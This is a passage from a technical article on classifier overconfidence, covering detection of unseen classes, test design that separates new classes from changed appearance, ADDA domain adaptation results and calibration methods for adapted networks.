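|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (known) | 0.991 | | |
| Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.883 | 37.4% |
| Clothing | 0.654 | 0.972 | 12.1% |
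| Greyscale photographs | 0.492 | 0.996 | 0.3% |
| Smoothed noise | 0.463 | 0.998 | 0.0% |
| Noise altered to raise the confidence | 1.000 | 0.031 | 100% |

Among the unaltered images, average confidence was lower for those that looked less like digits. Letters were the hardest case, partly because some are also valid digits, as when a handwritten O is identical to a 0. The last row shows that a search can find even noise images that the classifier mislabels with near certainty.

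The fall in confidence fits a broader pattern. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant close to the best prediction it could make without using the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each class its proportion in the training data, which is 0.1 for each of ten equally common classes.

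To measure how unfamiliar a dataset was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple discriminator to tell it apart from the training data. On eight datasets of images and text, the easier this was, the closer the predictions were to the constant. They also proposed a mechanism. The last layer of a classifier computes

s_k = w_k · φ(x) + b_k,

where φ(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the input and b_k is a constant called a bias. Unfamiliar inputs tended to produce features that the later layers' weights respond to only weakly, so the signal shrank from layer to layer. What remained were the biases, and these roughly reproduced the class proportions.

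The two results concern inputs that are far from the training data in different ways. In the theorem, the input grows without limit, and so do the scores. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the inputs are of ordinary size but contain patterns that the weights respond to weakly. Suppose there are two classes, and the top class's score leads the other's by 6 for a typical known image, giving a confidence of 0.998. If the lead for an unfamiliar image is only 1, the confidence is 0.73. But if the unfamiliar image shares a feature the classifier relies on, the lead may be as large as for a known image.

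This could explain the bags. Most may get low confidence, while a few with the outline of a boot get 0.99 and turn up in the search. Kang and colleagues found a similar exception when they altered MNIST digits to fool the classifier. The features became larger than for ordinary digits, and the predictions moved further from the constant.

There are two reasons not to rely on the drift as protection against unseen classes. First, Kang and colleagues tested changes of style, noise and subtype but kept the same classes, so their evidence on unseen classes is indirect. Second, the constant implies low confidence only if the training classes are roughly balanced. If 90% of the training scans show no tumour, a classifier that drifts to the class proportions will predict "no tumour" with a confidence of 0.9.

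Training can lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but it seems to help least when the unseen class resembles a known one. Hein and colleagues trained a second MNIST classifier to give uniform predictions on noise, including noise altered to raise its confidence. Average confidence fell from 0.654 to 0.239 on clothing, but only from 0.821 to 0.752 on letters. A classifier trained the same way on CIFAR-10 still had an average confidence of 0.764 on CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs of different classes.

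### Separating a new class from a changed appearance

A digit classifier tested on clothing encounters new classes and a new kind of picture at the same time. If its confidence falls, either change could be the cause. A two-by-two design separates them by testing all four combinations. Suppose that an animal classifier accepts these shares of the images:

| | Photographs, as in training | Drawings |
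|---|---|---|
| Known animals | 95% | 60% |
| Unseen animals | 85% | 50% |

In the full table, switching from photographs to drawings lowers acceptance by 35 percentage points, while switching from known to unseen animals lowers it by only 10. The confidence threshold would therefore reject 40% of the drawings of cats and dogs but accept 85% of the photographs of foxes. A tester who compared only photographs of known animals with drawings of unseen ones would see acceptance fall from 95% to 50%, and might wrongly conclude that the threshold is good at catching new classes.

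A learned generator's blur and other flaws change the appearance of every image it produces. If the tester compares generated foxes with real cats, these flaws may cause the low confidence on the foxes. The tester can avoid this problem by also building a generator of the known classes, of the same type and with a similar amount of training data, and comparing generated foxes with generated cats. Comparing real and generated images of each animal can then show how much the generator itself changes the confidence. This is easier with a renderer, since the same program can draw cones and cubes under both old and new lighting.

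Oza, Nguyen and Patel, in *Multiple Class Novelty Detection Under Data Distribution Shift*, tested known and unseen classes with and without distribution shift. They trained a novelty detector, a model that scores how familiar an input is, on the MNIST digits 0 to 4. It separated these from the MNIST digits 5 to 9 with an AUROC of 0.81, but the AUROC for the same task was only 0.63 on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. Both known and unseen digits scored as more novel on USPS, so the detector was likely to reject a known digit just because it came from a different collection.

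The same confusion affects larger benchmarks. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a test set of new classes whose images look as much as possible like the ImageNet photographs that the classifiers were trained on. They started from the larger collection that contains the usual thousand ImageNet classes and removed any class that was broader or narrower than a known one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed all living things, whose categories overlap in complicated ways, and spent 20 hours selecting classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by eye. They excluded viola, for example, because it looks like a violin. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

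Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 network architectures. In one comparison, they matched images of new classes with artistic renditions of known classes that were about equally far from the nearest ImageNet photograph. The newer detectors flagged the renditions more readily than the new classes. Zooming a photograph of an ostrich didn't change the classifier's answer, but it lowered the picture's rank by almost 40% under two of the newer detectors. The detectors responded strongly to changes in appearance even on networks with random weights, which have not learned any classes.

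The newer detectors were hardly better than the classifier's own confidence at finding new classes. Yang and colleagues attribute the newer detectors' advantage on older benchmarks to their being less likely to flag images from known classes that the classifier gets wrong. Flagging fewer of these images raises the score for detecting new classes, because the images belong to known classes, but a system would also accept more wrong answers.

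*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) describes a stricter task called full-spectrum detection. The detector has to separate new classes from known classes in both familiar and changed appearance, so if cats are a known class, rejecting drawings of cats doesn't improve its score. This task suits most uses better, but a single score doesn't show which of the four groups the detector handles badly, so the acceptance rate for each group is worth reporting.

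The classifier mislabels some drawings of known animals, so accepting all of them isn't ideal either. Detecting those mistakes is a separate problem, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that detectors designed for unfamiliar inputs are consistently worse at it than plain confidence. However, confidence responds to small changes in the features along only one direction. In one of the paper's networks, which has 768 features, small changes along the other 767 directions have almost no effect on it. Most feature-based detectors measure how well the classes are separated, which confidence already reflects.

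Shin and Kim instead measure how far an image is from training images of its predicted class, using only directions outside those in which images vary most. Adding this distance to confidence matched or improved the ranking of right over wrong answers in 382 of 385 tests. But the gains can be small. They were 0.08 and 0.42 percentage points of AUROC for two versions of the same network.

### Classifiers that can answer "unknown"

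Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting those that belong to none of them. According to *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the most popular approach is to reject any input for which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. This fails when an unseen class shares features with a known one. Methods that measure an input's distance to typical examples of each class have the same problem, because the unseen inputs lie close to those examples.

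Other methods generate artificial unknown inputs and train the classifier to reject them. A tester should then use a different generator and different classes from those used in training. Otherwise, a good result may show only that the classifier has learned to recognise the training generator's output.

Zhao and colleagues add random noise to the classifier's weights and measure how much its predictions change. In their data, predictions changed more for known inputs than for unknown ones, so they reject inputs whose predictions hardly change. Known and unknown inputs overlapped on this measure when their classes were similar, and the method then trains two more classifiers to sort the remaining inputs. It outperformed five earlier methods on most metrics.

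Zhao and colleagues put a fifth of the samples from the unknown classes into the validation data, and they chose settings such as the rejection threshold by performance on that data. Although the original training excluded these classes, the tuning used examples of them, which a deployed system would not have. A stricter test uses one group of unseen classes to choose the threshold and another to measure the result.

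Another way to simplify the task is to train a model to predict the reward for each action, including abstaining. Kang and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns 0.1 · 1 − 0.9 · 4 = −3.5 points on average. As the model's predictions drift towards these averages on unfamiliar inputs, abstaining comes to have the highest predicted reward. The model abstained more often as the shift increased, while an ordinary classifier never did. But these tests again used changed versions of known classes, so they don't show that the model would abstain on an unseen class, such as a fox.

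Averages over many unseen classes can hide large differences between them. *From Flows to Functions* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2025) identifies household devices, such as cameras and voice assistants, from the network services they use. The method compares a device's activity over eight days with stored profiles of 13 known types, and rejects the device if even the best match is unusually poor. In tests on 22 unseen types, it rejected ten more than 99% of the time and three others more than half of the time, but could not reliably reject the remaining nine.

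Of the mistakes that the method accepted, 49% were labelled as an internet camera and 31% as a voice assistant, both known types. Average precision fell from 0.98 on known devices to 0.79 when unseen ones were included. For the camera, precision fell by as much as 0.90, so most of the devices labelled as that camera were something else.

The method compares profiles without a neural network, so this kind of concentration is not unique to softmax. One possible cause is the rejection rule, which sets the minimum similarity at three standard deviations below the training average. A device whose behaviour varies a lot therefore gets a lenient threshold, and the voice assistant's behaviour had changed enough over time to cause errors in an earlier test. Stricter thresholds for these two types might remove many of the mistakes, but someone would have to test this on more unseen devices.

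Unseen classes are also a problem for classifiers that return a set of possible labels. Conformal prediction outputs such a set and guarantees that it contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Xie and colleagues show that the usual guarantee depends on every label having appeared in the data. If 5% of inputs belong to new classes, the probability can fall from 90% to 85%. They propose testing whether the label is likely to be new and, if so, adding a placeholder for all unseen classes to the set.

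### What counts as unseen

Even with a simple classifier, it isn't always clear whether a class is new. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles, which may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat would then be an unfamiliar kind of animal rather than something entirely new. They tried to exclude such cases from their dataset. A tester interested in a particular use may want to keep them, but should report them separately from objects that resemble no known class.

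It is harder to say whether a class is unseen when the model was pretrained on a very large collection of web images. A class may be missing from the list of possible answers, from the labelled examples used to train the classifier, or from all of the pretraining images. The bags left out of Fashion-MNIST were unseen in all three senses, because the classifier started from random weights. If a developer takes a pretrained network and trains only its last layer on five kinds of clothing, the network has almost certainly already processed thousands of pictures of bags, some of them probably with captions.

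Leaving bags out of that last step is still a useful test of how the classifier behaves when the correct answer is unavailable. But it probably makes unseen classes look easier to detect than they are. The pretrained features may already distinguish bags from boots, even if they can't distinguish a truly new object from a familiar one. A good result on held-out bags is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would handle objects that were also missing from pretraining.

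Testers rarely know the contents of a web-scale collection in enough detail to prove that a class is absent. They can use objects that did not exist when the collection was made, such as a new product or a newly designed road sign. There will be few photographs of such an object to train a generator on, but a tester who has its design can render it in as many scenes as the test requires.

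## Testing a classifier before and after adversarial adaptation

A developer with unlabelled images from the target domain can adapt a classifier to them, and then needs to know whether the adapted classifier is better than the original. Overall accuracy on the target domain is not enough to decide this, because adaptation can raise it while making some confident answers less reliable or ruining performance on the source domain. Both problems have occurred in tests of adversarial discriminative domain adaptation (ADDA).

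### How ADDA works

Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, divide a classifier into an encoder M, which turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier C, which turns features into class probabilities. They add a discriminator D, which receives features and returns the probability that they came from a source image. Training has five steps:

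1. Train a source encoder M_s and the classifier C together on labelled source images, minimising L_cls = −E_source[log C(M_s(x))_y], where the subscript y picks out the probability of the correct class.
2. Freeze M_s and C, and copy the weights of M_s into a new target encoder M_t.
3. Update D to tell source features from target features, minimising L_D = −E_source[log D(M_s(x))] − E_target[log(1 − D(M_t(x)))].
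4. Update M_t so that D takes target features for source features, minimising L_M = −E_target[log D(M_t(x))].
5. Alternate between steps 3 and 4, then classify target images with C(M_t(x)).

Some earlier methods trained the encoder to maximise L_D instead of minimising L_M. Both objectives push the features in the same direction, but maximising L_D gives the encoder almost no gradient early in training, when the discriminator D easily tells the domains apart. If D gives a target image a 0.01 probability of being a source image, the gradient with respect to D's raw score has magnitude 0.01 for L_D and 0.99 for L_M.

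L_M contains no class labels. Suppose 0s and 1s are equally common, and M_t gives every target 0 the features of a source 1 and every target 1 the features of a source 0. The two sets of features would match perfectly, but the classifier would get all of these digits wrong. The main protection against this is the copying in step 2. Chadha and Andreopoulos (2018), in *Improved Techniques for Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, explain that the copied weights make the two sets of features overlap from the start and give the target features some initial grouping by class. But if the original classifier already confuses two digits in the target domain, ADDA has no labels to correct the confusion. Their own method gives the discriminator a separate output for each source class, and they report improvements over ADDA of up to 21%.

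Matching the features can cause errors when a class is more common in one domain than in the other. About 19% of the digits in SVHN are 1s, compared with 11% in MNIST. If the features of MNIST images matched those of SVHN images perfectly, the classifier would label about the same share of images as 1s in both datasets, so at least 8 in every 100 MNIST images would be other digits labelled as 1s.

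### Results on digits and depth images

Tzeng and colleagues report that adapting from SVHN to MNIST raised accuracy on MNIST from 0.601 to 0.760. Adapting between MNIST and USPS, both collections of handwritten digits, raised accuracy from 0.752 to 0.894 on USPS and from 0.571 to 0.901 on MNIST.

They also tried a harder shift, adapting a network trained on colour photographs of 19 kinds of indoor object to images made from depth measurements. Overall accuracy rose from 0.139 to 0.211, while a network trained on labelled depth images reached 0.468. The paper describes the first two figures as averages over classes, but they are the shares of all 2,401 images classified correctly. Averaged over classes, accuracy rose from 0.061 to 0.123. Both are large relative improvements, but 611 of the images were chairs, so a classifier that always answered "chair" would have had an overall accuracy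 of 0.254.

The results for individual classes were mixed. Multiplying the accuracies that Tzeng and colleagues give by the number of images in each class yields these counts:

| Class | Images | Right before ADDA | Right after ADDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 611 | 115 | 210 |
| Counter | 103 | 3 | 46 |
| Lamp | 144 | 10 | 42 |
| Pillow | 276 | 162 | 82 |
| Door | 129 | 6 | 3 |
| Desk | 122 | 5 | 3 |
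| Night stand | 51 | 2 | 1 |

The losses on doors, desks and night stands total six images, so they may well be due to chance. Bathtubs, dressers and toilets stayed at zero.

The loss on pillows is much larger, but the adapted classifier isn't necessarily worse at recognising them. The original classifier labelled more than 1,200 images, most of the dataset, as pillows. Only 162 of those were pillows, so fewer than 14% of its "pillow" labels were right. If the adapted classifier labelled fewer than about 600 images as pillows, its "pillow" labels became more reliable even though it found only half as many pillows. A before-and-after test therefore needs to measure accuracy by predicted class as well as by true class.

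### Accuracy on confident samples

Booth and colleagues repeated the SVHN-to-MNIST experiment. Accuracy on MNIST was 0.61 for the baseline, which they trained on SVHN alone, and 0.71 for the adapted classifier. They then trained a GAN on MNIST and searched it, for each classifier and each digit, for images with a requested confidence of 1. They labelled ten images per predicted digit by hand, without stating how they chose the ten. The table shows the share of these answers that were right:

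| Predicted digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| ADDA | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.72 |

Booth and colleagues conclude that the adapted classifier is more overconfident than the baseline and warn against deploying such models without checking their calibration. The warning is sensible, since both classifiers were nearly certain of answers that were wrong at least a fifth of the time. But the evidence for a difference between them is weak. If each set of 100 images is a simple random sample, the difference of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.06 and a p-value of about 0.18. Accounting for the fixed ten images per digit reduces the standard error to about 0.05 and the p-value to about 0.11. Both calculations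 assume independent images, which MCMC samples are not, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Almost all of the difference comes from the digit 1. Without that column, the averages are 0.82 and 0.80. For "1" alone, six right out of ten against none would give a p-value of about 0.01 if someone had chosen that digit in advance. Correcting for the choice among ten digits raises it to about 0.1.

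All of the images that the adapted classifier confidently labelled as 1s were 0s. Real 1s are common in MNIST, so a representative sample of confident "1" predictions should include some if the classifier still recognised a reasonable share of them with high confidence. Adaptation may have nearly destroyed its ability to recognise 1s. Its overall accuracy of 0.71 doesn't rule this out, because it could get every 1 wrong and still reach 0.71 by classifying 80% of the other digits correctly. Or the sampler may have got stuck in one group of 0s and never reached the 1s. Running the classifier on the real 1s in the MNIST test set would take seconds and show which explanation is right.

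The baseline classifier was right on 80% of its confident samples and 61% of all MNIST images, a gap of 19 percentage points. For the adapted classifier, the gap was 1 point. The difference between these gaps is about three standard errors, so chance in the labelled sample alone is unlikely to explain it. This suggests that high confidence is a weaker sign of a correct prediction after adaptation. However, the overall figures come from real images in their natural proportions, while the confident samples come from a GAN and are balanced by predicted class, so part of the difference may be unrelated to confidence.

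The gap also depends on how many answers are confident. If a share c of answers is confident, a of those are right and b of the rest are right, then

overall accuracy = c · a + (1 − c) · b

Booth and colleagues don't give c for either classifier. If the baseline were confident on half of all images and the adapted classifier on 95%, b would be 0.42 and 0.52 respectively, so confidence would still be informative for both. But confident errors would make up 10% of all the baseline's answers and 27% of the adapted classifier's. For a system that acts on confident answers, this increase would matter far more than the change from 0.80 to 0.72.

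This comparison did not really need a generator. MNIST has 10,000 labelled test images, and measuring each classifier's accuracy on the ones it classifies confidently would be more precise and would not depend on a GAN. In a real adaptation problem the target labels are missing, but a tester who has time to label 200 generated images could label 200 real ones instead.

### A replication and the source domain

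The original experiments measured accuracy only on the target. Choi, Rodriguez and Young (2024), in *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification*, wrote their own version of ADDA, ran it on all six pairings of MNIST, USPS and SVHN, and then tested the adapted classifier on the source as well:

| Source → target | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after | Source accuracy before | Source accuracy after |
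|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → MNIST | 0.571 | 0.691 | 0.869 | 0.366 |
| SVHN → USPS | 0.597 | 0.606 | 0.869 | 0.778 |
| MNIST → USPS | 0.431 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.984 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 0.237 | 0.329 | 0.988 | 0.978 |
| USPS → MNIST | 0.573 | 0.766 | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| USPS → SVHN | 0.257 | 0.254 | 0.952 | 0.941 |

The 12-point gain for SVHN to MNIST is similar to Booth and colleagues' 10 points and smaller than the 16 points in the original paper. Choi and colleagues had limited computing time and used the same number of training rounds for every pairing, so better tuning might have raised some of these figures. They also don't report how much the results vary across repeated runs, so the tiny changes for SVHN to USPS and USPS to SVHN can't be interpreted.

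The drop on the source, from 0.869 to 0.366, is by far the largest change in the table. Choi and colleagues suggest that SVHN's features differ so much from those of handwritten digits that the adapted encoder can no longer map house numbers to features the classifier can use. When they plotted the adapted encoder's features for SVHN images, they found one large cluster and one small one, with similar proportions of all ten digits in each.

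The developer can avoid this loss if each image's domain is known. ADDA leaves the source encoder unchanged, so the developer can keep it for house numbers and use the adapted encoder only for handwritten digits. If a single encoder has to handle both, the adapted one is worse overall once more than about 19% of the inputs are house numbers, because it loses 50 points on house numbers and gains only 12 on handwritten digits. Chadha and Andreopoulos propose training the target encoder on source examples too, to reduce overfitting, and this might also limit the loss on the source.

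The replication partly supports the finding about confident 1s. Choi and colleagues report that the adapted classifiers often mistook 7s, 0s and 4s for 1s. They also found that the classifiers generally recognised 1s most accurately, probably because they predicted 1 so often. Confusion between 0s and 1s is therefore not unique to Booth and colleagues' GAN or training run. But if the adapted classifier in Booth and colleagues' experiment was also good at recognising real 1s, a stuck sampler becomes the more likely reason why all of its confident 1s were 0s.

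The evidence that ADDA causes too many "1" answers is indirect. Choi and colleagues found that the classifier adapted from SVHN to MNIST answered "1" most often, but they tested it on SVHN images, where 1 is the most common digit. They discuss confusion patterns only for the adapted classifiers, so it isn't clear which mistakes the original classifiers already made. Before adaptation, Booth and colleagues' baseline was wrong on four of its ten confident "1" answers.

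### A before-and-after protocol

These experiments suggest the following procedure for comparing an original classifier with its adapted version:

1. Train at least five source classifiers with different random seeds, and adapt each one separately.
2. Draw one set of latent vectors from one generator, without searching for any particular confidence, and run every classifier on the same images. Have people label each image once, without showing them any predictions. Do the same with a random sample of real target images.
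3. Test both versions on held-out source images, and also on the mixture of source and target images that the system will receive in use.
4. Report accuracy by true class and by predicted class. Give the average with classes in their natural proportions and with equal weights, since the two can rank the classifiers differently.
5. Report the share of answers above the confidence threshold and the share of those that are wrong. Then compare the two versions again on an equal share of inputs, such as the half on which each is most confident.
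6. Search for confident errors in each version, using the same sampler settings and the same starting points. Run the images from each search through the other version.

Using the same images for both versions saves a lot of labelling. Suppose that people label 1,000 generated digits, and accuracy is 0.61 before adaptation and 0.71 after. Suppose also that adaptation corrects 170 mistakes and introduces 70 new ones. The standard error of the gain is then

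√(170 + 70 − 100²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.015

With a separate set of 1,000 images for each version, it would be 0.021. For the same precision, the paired comparison needs about half as many images per version and about a quarter as many labels, because each label is used for both versions. It also distinguishes corrected mistakes from new ones. Booth and colleagues could not pair their images because each search produced a different set.

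Labeling more images doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only one training run. Suppose the change in accuracy on confident answers varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the tester can label 500 images per version. Using them all on one pair of classifiers gives a standard error of about 0.057, most of it from the variation between runs. Testing five pairs, with 100 images per version in each, lowers it to about 0.035 and estimates ADDA's typical effect across runs. A developer deploying one particular adapted classifier also needs enough labels to test that one.

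The searches in step 6 help to explain the differences that the random samples reveal. If the original classifier labels the adapted classifier's false 1s correctly, adaptation introduced those mistakes. If both versions label them as 1s, adaptation merely failed to remove them. A tester can also search for disagreement directly. *Generating Samples to Probe Trained Models* (2025) describes a general framework for sampling inputs that answer a chosen question about trained models, and includes "model-contrastive" samples among its queries. With Booth and colleagues' sampler, a tester could request a confidence of 1 in "0" from the original classifier and a confidence of 1 in "1" from the adapted one, and weight each image by

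exp(−[(1 − f_before(x)_0)² + (1 − f_after(x)_1)²] / (2σ²))

People still have to decide which classifier is right about each image.

Running ADDA once with fresh unlabelled source images in place of the target images would also show how much the adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, because there is no shift to correct.

### Keeping the target data apart

Such a test can use target images to adapt the classifier, train the generator and measure the results. The tester should divide the images among these uses before starting.

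If the same images are used to adapt the classifier and to train the generator, any near-copies the generator produces may favour the adapted classifier, because its encoder has already trained on those images and the original classifier's has not. Booth and colleagues used MNIST for both. Their adapted classifier did worse on the confident samples, which an overlap would not easily explain, since it should have helped that classifier.

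The images for measuring results should be separate from both. In the depth experiment, Tzeng and colleagues tested on the same 2,401 images they had used, without labels, for adaptation. That is reasonable if the aim is to label one fixed collection, but it doesn't show how the adapted classifier would do on new depth images.

With 70,000 images, as in MNIST, a tester could use 30,000 for adaptation, 30,000 for the generator and 10,000 for measurement. Related images, such as all digits by one writer, all scans of one patient or all frames of one video, should go into the same part, because otherwise near-duplicates will end up in different parts. A renderer built without target images avoids the overlap between generator and adaptation data.

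The tester has to decide how long to run the adversarial training and which settings to use. If the tester chooses by accuracy on labelled target images, the adapted classifier benefits from labels that unsupervised adaptation is supposed to do without. Choi and colleagues replaced their first, smaller discriminator because of poor performance, but they don't say which data they used to judge this. The tester should make these choices using only source data and unlabelled target data, or use a separate labelled set and report doing so.

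When there are only a few thousand target images, dividing them makes both the adaptation and the generator worse. One solution is to set aside the labelled test images and split the rest into halves P and Q. The tester adapts the classifier on P and trains the generator on Q, then swaps the halves and repeats the comparison. This doubles the training time but uses every remaining image for both tasks, while keeping the classifier's adaptation images separate from the generator's training images in each comparison. If the halves are too small to train a usable generator, it is better to drop the generator and put the labelling effort into real target images.

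## Calibration and unseen classes after domain adaptation

Booth and colleagues compared a digit classifier before and after ADDA using one training run and 200 hand-labelled images. That is too little evidence to show whether adaptation usually makes confident answers less reliable. Other researchers have measured calibration for many adaptation methods on larger collections of photographs, and found that methods that match target features to source features tend to raise accuracy but worsen overconfidence. Some newer methods improve both accuracy and calibration.

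### Accuracy and calibration across methods

Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, compared a network trained only on source data with networks adapted in several ways. Their main test used Office-Home, which has images of 65 kinds of object in four styles (artistic pictures, clip art, product photographs and ordinary photographs). Adapting from each style to each of the others gives 12 tasks. The adapted networks had higher target accuracy than the unadapted one, but also a higher expected calibration error (ECE). The same was true on Office-31, which has 31 kinds of object, and when adapting from ImageNet photographs to sketches.

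The calibration errors were large. CDAN is an adversarial method whose discriminator also uses the classifier's predictions. After adapting from art to clip art, it had an accuracy of 49.4% and an ECE of 0.402. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 0.90, although about half of its answers were wrong. It did better after adapting from ordinary photographs to product photographs, with an accuracy of 80.7% and an ECE of 0.145.

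### Why matching features keeps confidence high

A classifier computes its confidence from the features that the encoder produces. If target features have exactly the same distribution as source features, anything computed from them has the same distribution too, so

average confidence on target = average confidence on source

This holds whatever the target accuracy is. The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so

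ECE on target ≥ |average confidence on source − accuracy on target|

Suppose a classifier is calibrated on the source domain, where its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95. If its accuracy on the matched target is 0.70, its ECE there is at least 0.25.

An unadapted classifier is often less confident on the target, because unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker features, as Kang and colleagues found. Suppose its confidence there is 0.75 and its accuracy is 0.60, a gap of 0.15. If adaptation then raises accuracy to 0.70 and confidence to 0.95, the gap grows to 0.25. The user gets more right answers but loses most of the drop in confidence that signalled a problem. In practice the features never match perfectly, so this argument is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. Adaptation should do no harm if target accuracy rises to nearly the source level, because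 high confidence is then justified.

### Temperature scaling

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every class score by a number T before softmax:

p_k = exp(s_k / T) / (exp(s_1 / T) + … + exp(s_K / T))

A temperature T above 1 lowers the classifier's confidence but keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. With two classes, if the top class's logit is 3 higher than the other's, the confidence is 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2. The developer normally chooses T using labelled validation images, but in unsupervised adaptation only the source images have labels.

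This makes T too low. Suppose the lead is 3 for every image in both domains. If accuracy is 0.90 on the source, a T of 1.37 brings confidence down to 0.90. If accuracy is 0.70 on the target, the right T is 3.54, and using 1.37 leaves the classifier overconfident by 0.20. In *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, Penso and Goldberger (2024) found such a difference for a version of CDAN on nine Office-Home tasks, where the average T was 1.87 with source labels and 2.86 with target labels.

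Wang and colleagues' method, TransCal, gives more weight to source images that resemble target images. It estimates the weights by training a simple model on the adapted features to distinguish the two domains, and then makes the largest weights less extreme. On nine Office-Home tasks, TransCal reduced CDAN's average ECE from 0.268 to 0.135. Ordinary temperature scaling reduced it to 0.168 with source labels and 0.062 with target labels.

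Wang and colleagues point out that bringing the features of the two domains closer together makes the weighted estimate less noisy. But if the features matched exactly, nothing would distinguish the domains, so every weight would be 1 and the method would do little more than ordinary calibration on the source. Penso and Goldberger also checked whether the source images that look most like the target are harder to classify. In adaptation from art to clip art, accuracy was about the same however closely the source images resembled the target.

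Penso and Goldberger's own method, UTDC, works on the target images directly:

1. Estimate the target accuracy without labels. The main version makes 50 altered copies of the labelled source images, for instance by cropping or blurring them. It fits a straight line relating accuracy on each copy to the copy's Fréchet distance from the original, then uses the target's distance to predict accuracy there.
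2. Sort the source images by confidence into bins of equal size, and multiply each bin's accuracy by the ratio of estimated target accuracy to source accuracy. If these are 0.70 and 0.90, a bin with an accuracy of 0.99 gets an estimate of 0.77.
3. Sort the target images into the same number of bins, and choose the T that brings their average confidences closest to the estimates.

The table shows average ECE, computed with bins of equal size, for DANN, an adversarial method similar to ADDA that uses one encoder for both domains. VisDA has rendered objects as its source domain and real objects as its target, and DomainNet covers six styles, including sketches and paintings.

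| Calibration | Office-Home | VisDA | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 0.332 | 0.136 |
| Source labels | 0.137 | 0.265 | 0.093 |
| TransCal | 0.296 | 0.435 | 0.252 |
| UTDC | 0.103 | 0.131 | 0.068 |
| Target labels | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.012 |

TransCal made calibration worse than leaving the network alone, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' results. On VisDA, they had used it to reduce the ECE of another adaptation method, MCD, from 0.257 to 0.078. The difference in adaptation methods may explain some of the disagreement, and the difference in tasks probably matters too. Wang and colleagues' nine-task average leaves out the tasks that start from product photographs, which Penso and Goldberger include. On one of these, product photographs to clip art, TransCal reduced the ECE only from 0.421 to 0.404, as Wang and colleagues report in their appendix. In *Confidence Calibration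 of Deep Learning Systems*, a thesis posted online in August 2026, Penso (2025) concludes that existing calibration methods for adapted models often fail in practice, particularly when the domains are very different.

UTDC depends on its accuracy estimate, which was off by an average of 3.3 percentage points for Office-Home and 5.0 for VisDA. Garg and colleagues' results show that such estimates can be much worse on unfamiliar shifts. The developer can avoid this problem by labelling a few hundred random target images and using them to choose T directly. But even a well-chosen T doesn't help separate correct answers from wrong ones if the classifier is equally confident in both.

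### Self-training and segmentation

Adaptation does not always worsen calibration. *DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. It used self-training methods, in which a teacher network predicts labels for the target images and a student network trains on those predictions along with the labelled source images. This procedure does not force the features of the two domains to match.

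In all 16 of Li and colleagues' comparisons, ECE was lower after adaptation. Using DAFormer to adapt a network from computer-generated street scenes to real ones lowered its ECE from 0.210 to 0.126. Most of the street-scene networks were transformers, but an older ResNet also improved, from 0.294 to 0.229, so the transformer architecture can't fully explain the improvement. Li and colleagues balance the classes when computing these figures, which makes them hard to compare with the Office-Home figures.

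Confident errors can become a bigger problem without raising the ECE. On one pair of electron-microscope collections, adaptation reduced the ECE from 0.207 to 0.198, but the negative log-likelihood rose from 0.83 to 1.60. The negative log-likelihood is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. Since −log p is 0.9 when p is 0.4 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, a few very confident errors can raise the average a lot. Reporting the share of confident errors alongside the ECE would make such a change easier to notice.

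DA-Cal adds a small network that chooses a separate temperature for each pixel. To train it, Li and colleagues soften the teacher's labels with these temperatures, update a copy of the segmentation network on them, and measure how well the copy does on images that combine pieces from both domains. The temperature network learns to choose values that improve this result. For DAFormer, DA-Cal reduced the ECE from 0.126 to 0.058, while temperature scaling with source labels reduced it to 0.103. Segmentation quality also rose slightly, from 68.3 to 69.4 on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with the correct regions. However, the result on the mixed images depends partly on the teacher's labels for the target, so an error that the teacher makes consistently could go uncorrected.

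### When class shares differ

Matching features also causes errors when class shares differ, as with the 1s in SVHN and MNIST. Suppose that positives are 50% of the source and 90% of the target. If the features match exactly, the classifier labels the same share q of inputs as positive in both domains. Each false positive raises the share of positive answers above the true share and each false negative lowers it, so the error rate is at least the difference between the two shares:

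source error + target error ≥ |q − 0.5| + |q − 0.9| ≥ 0.4

With q = 0.5, the source error can be zero, but at least 40% of the target predictions are wrong. With q = 0.7, at least 20% are wrong in each domain. ADDA leaves the source encoder and the classifier unchanged, so if they were accurate on the source, nearly all of the errors are in the target domain. A classifier that didn't match the features could in principle be perfect in both domains.

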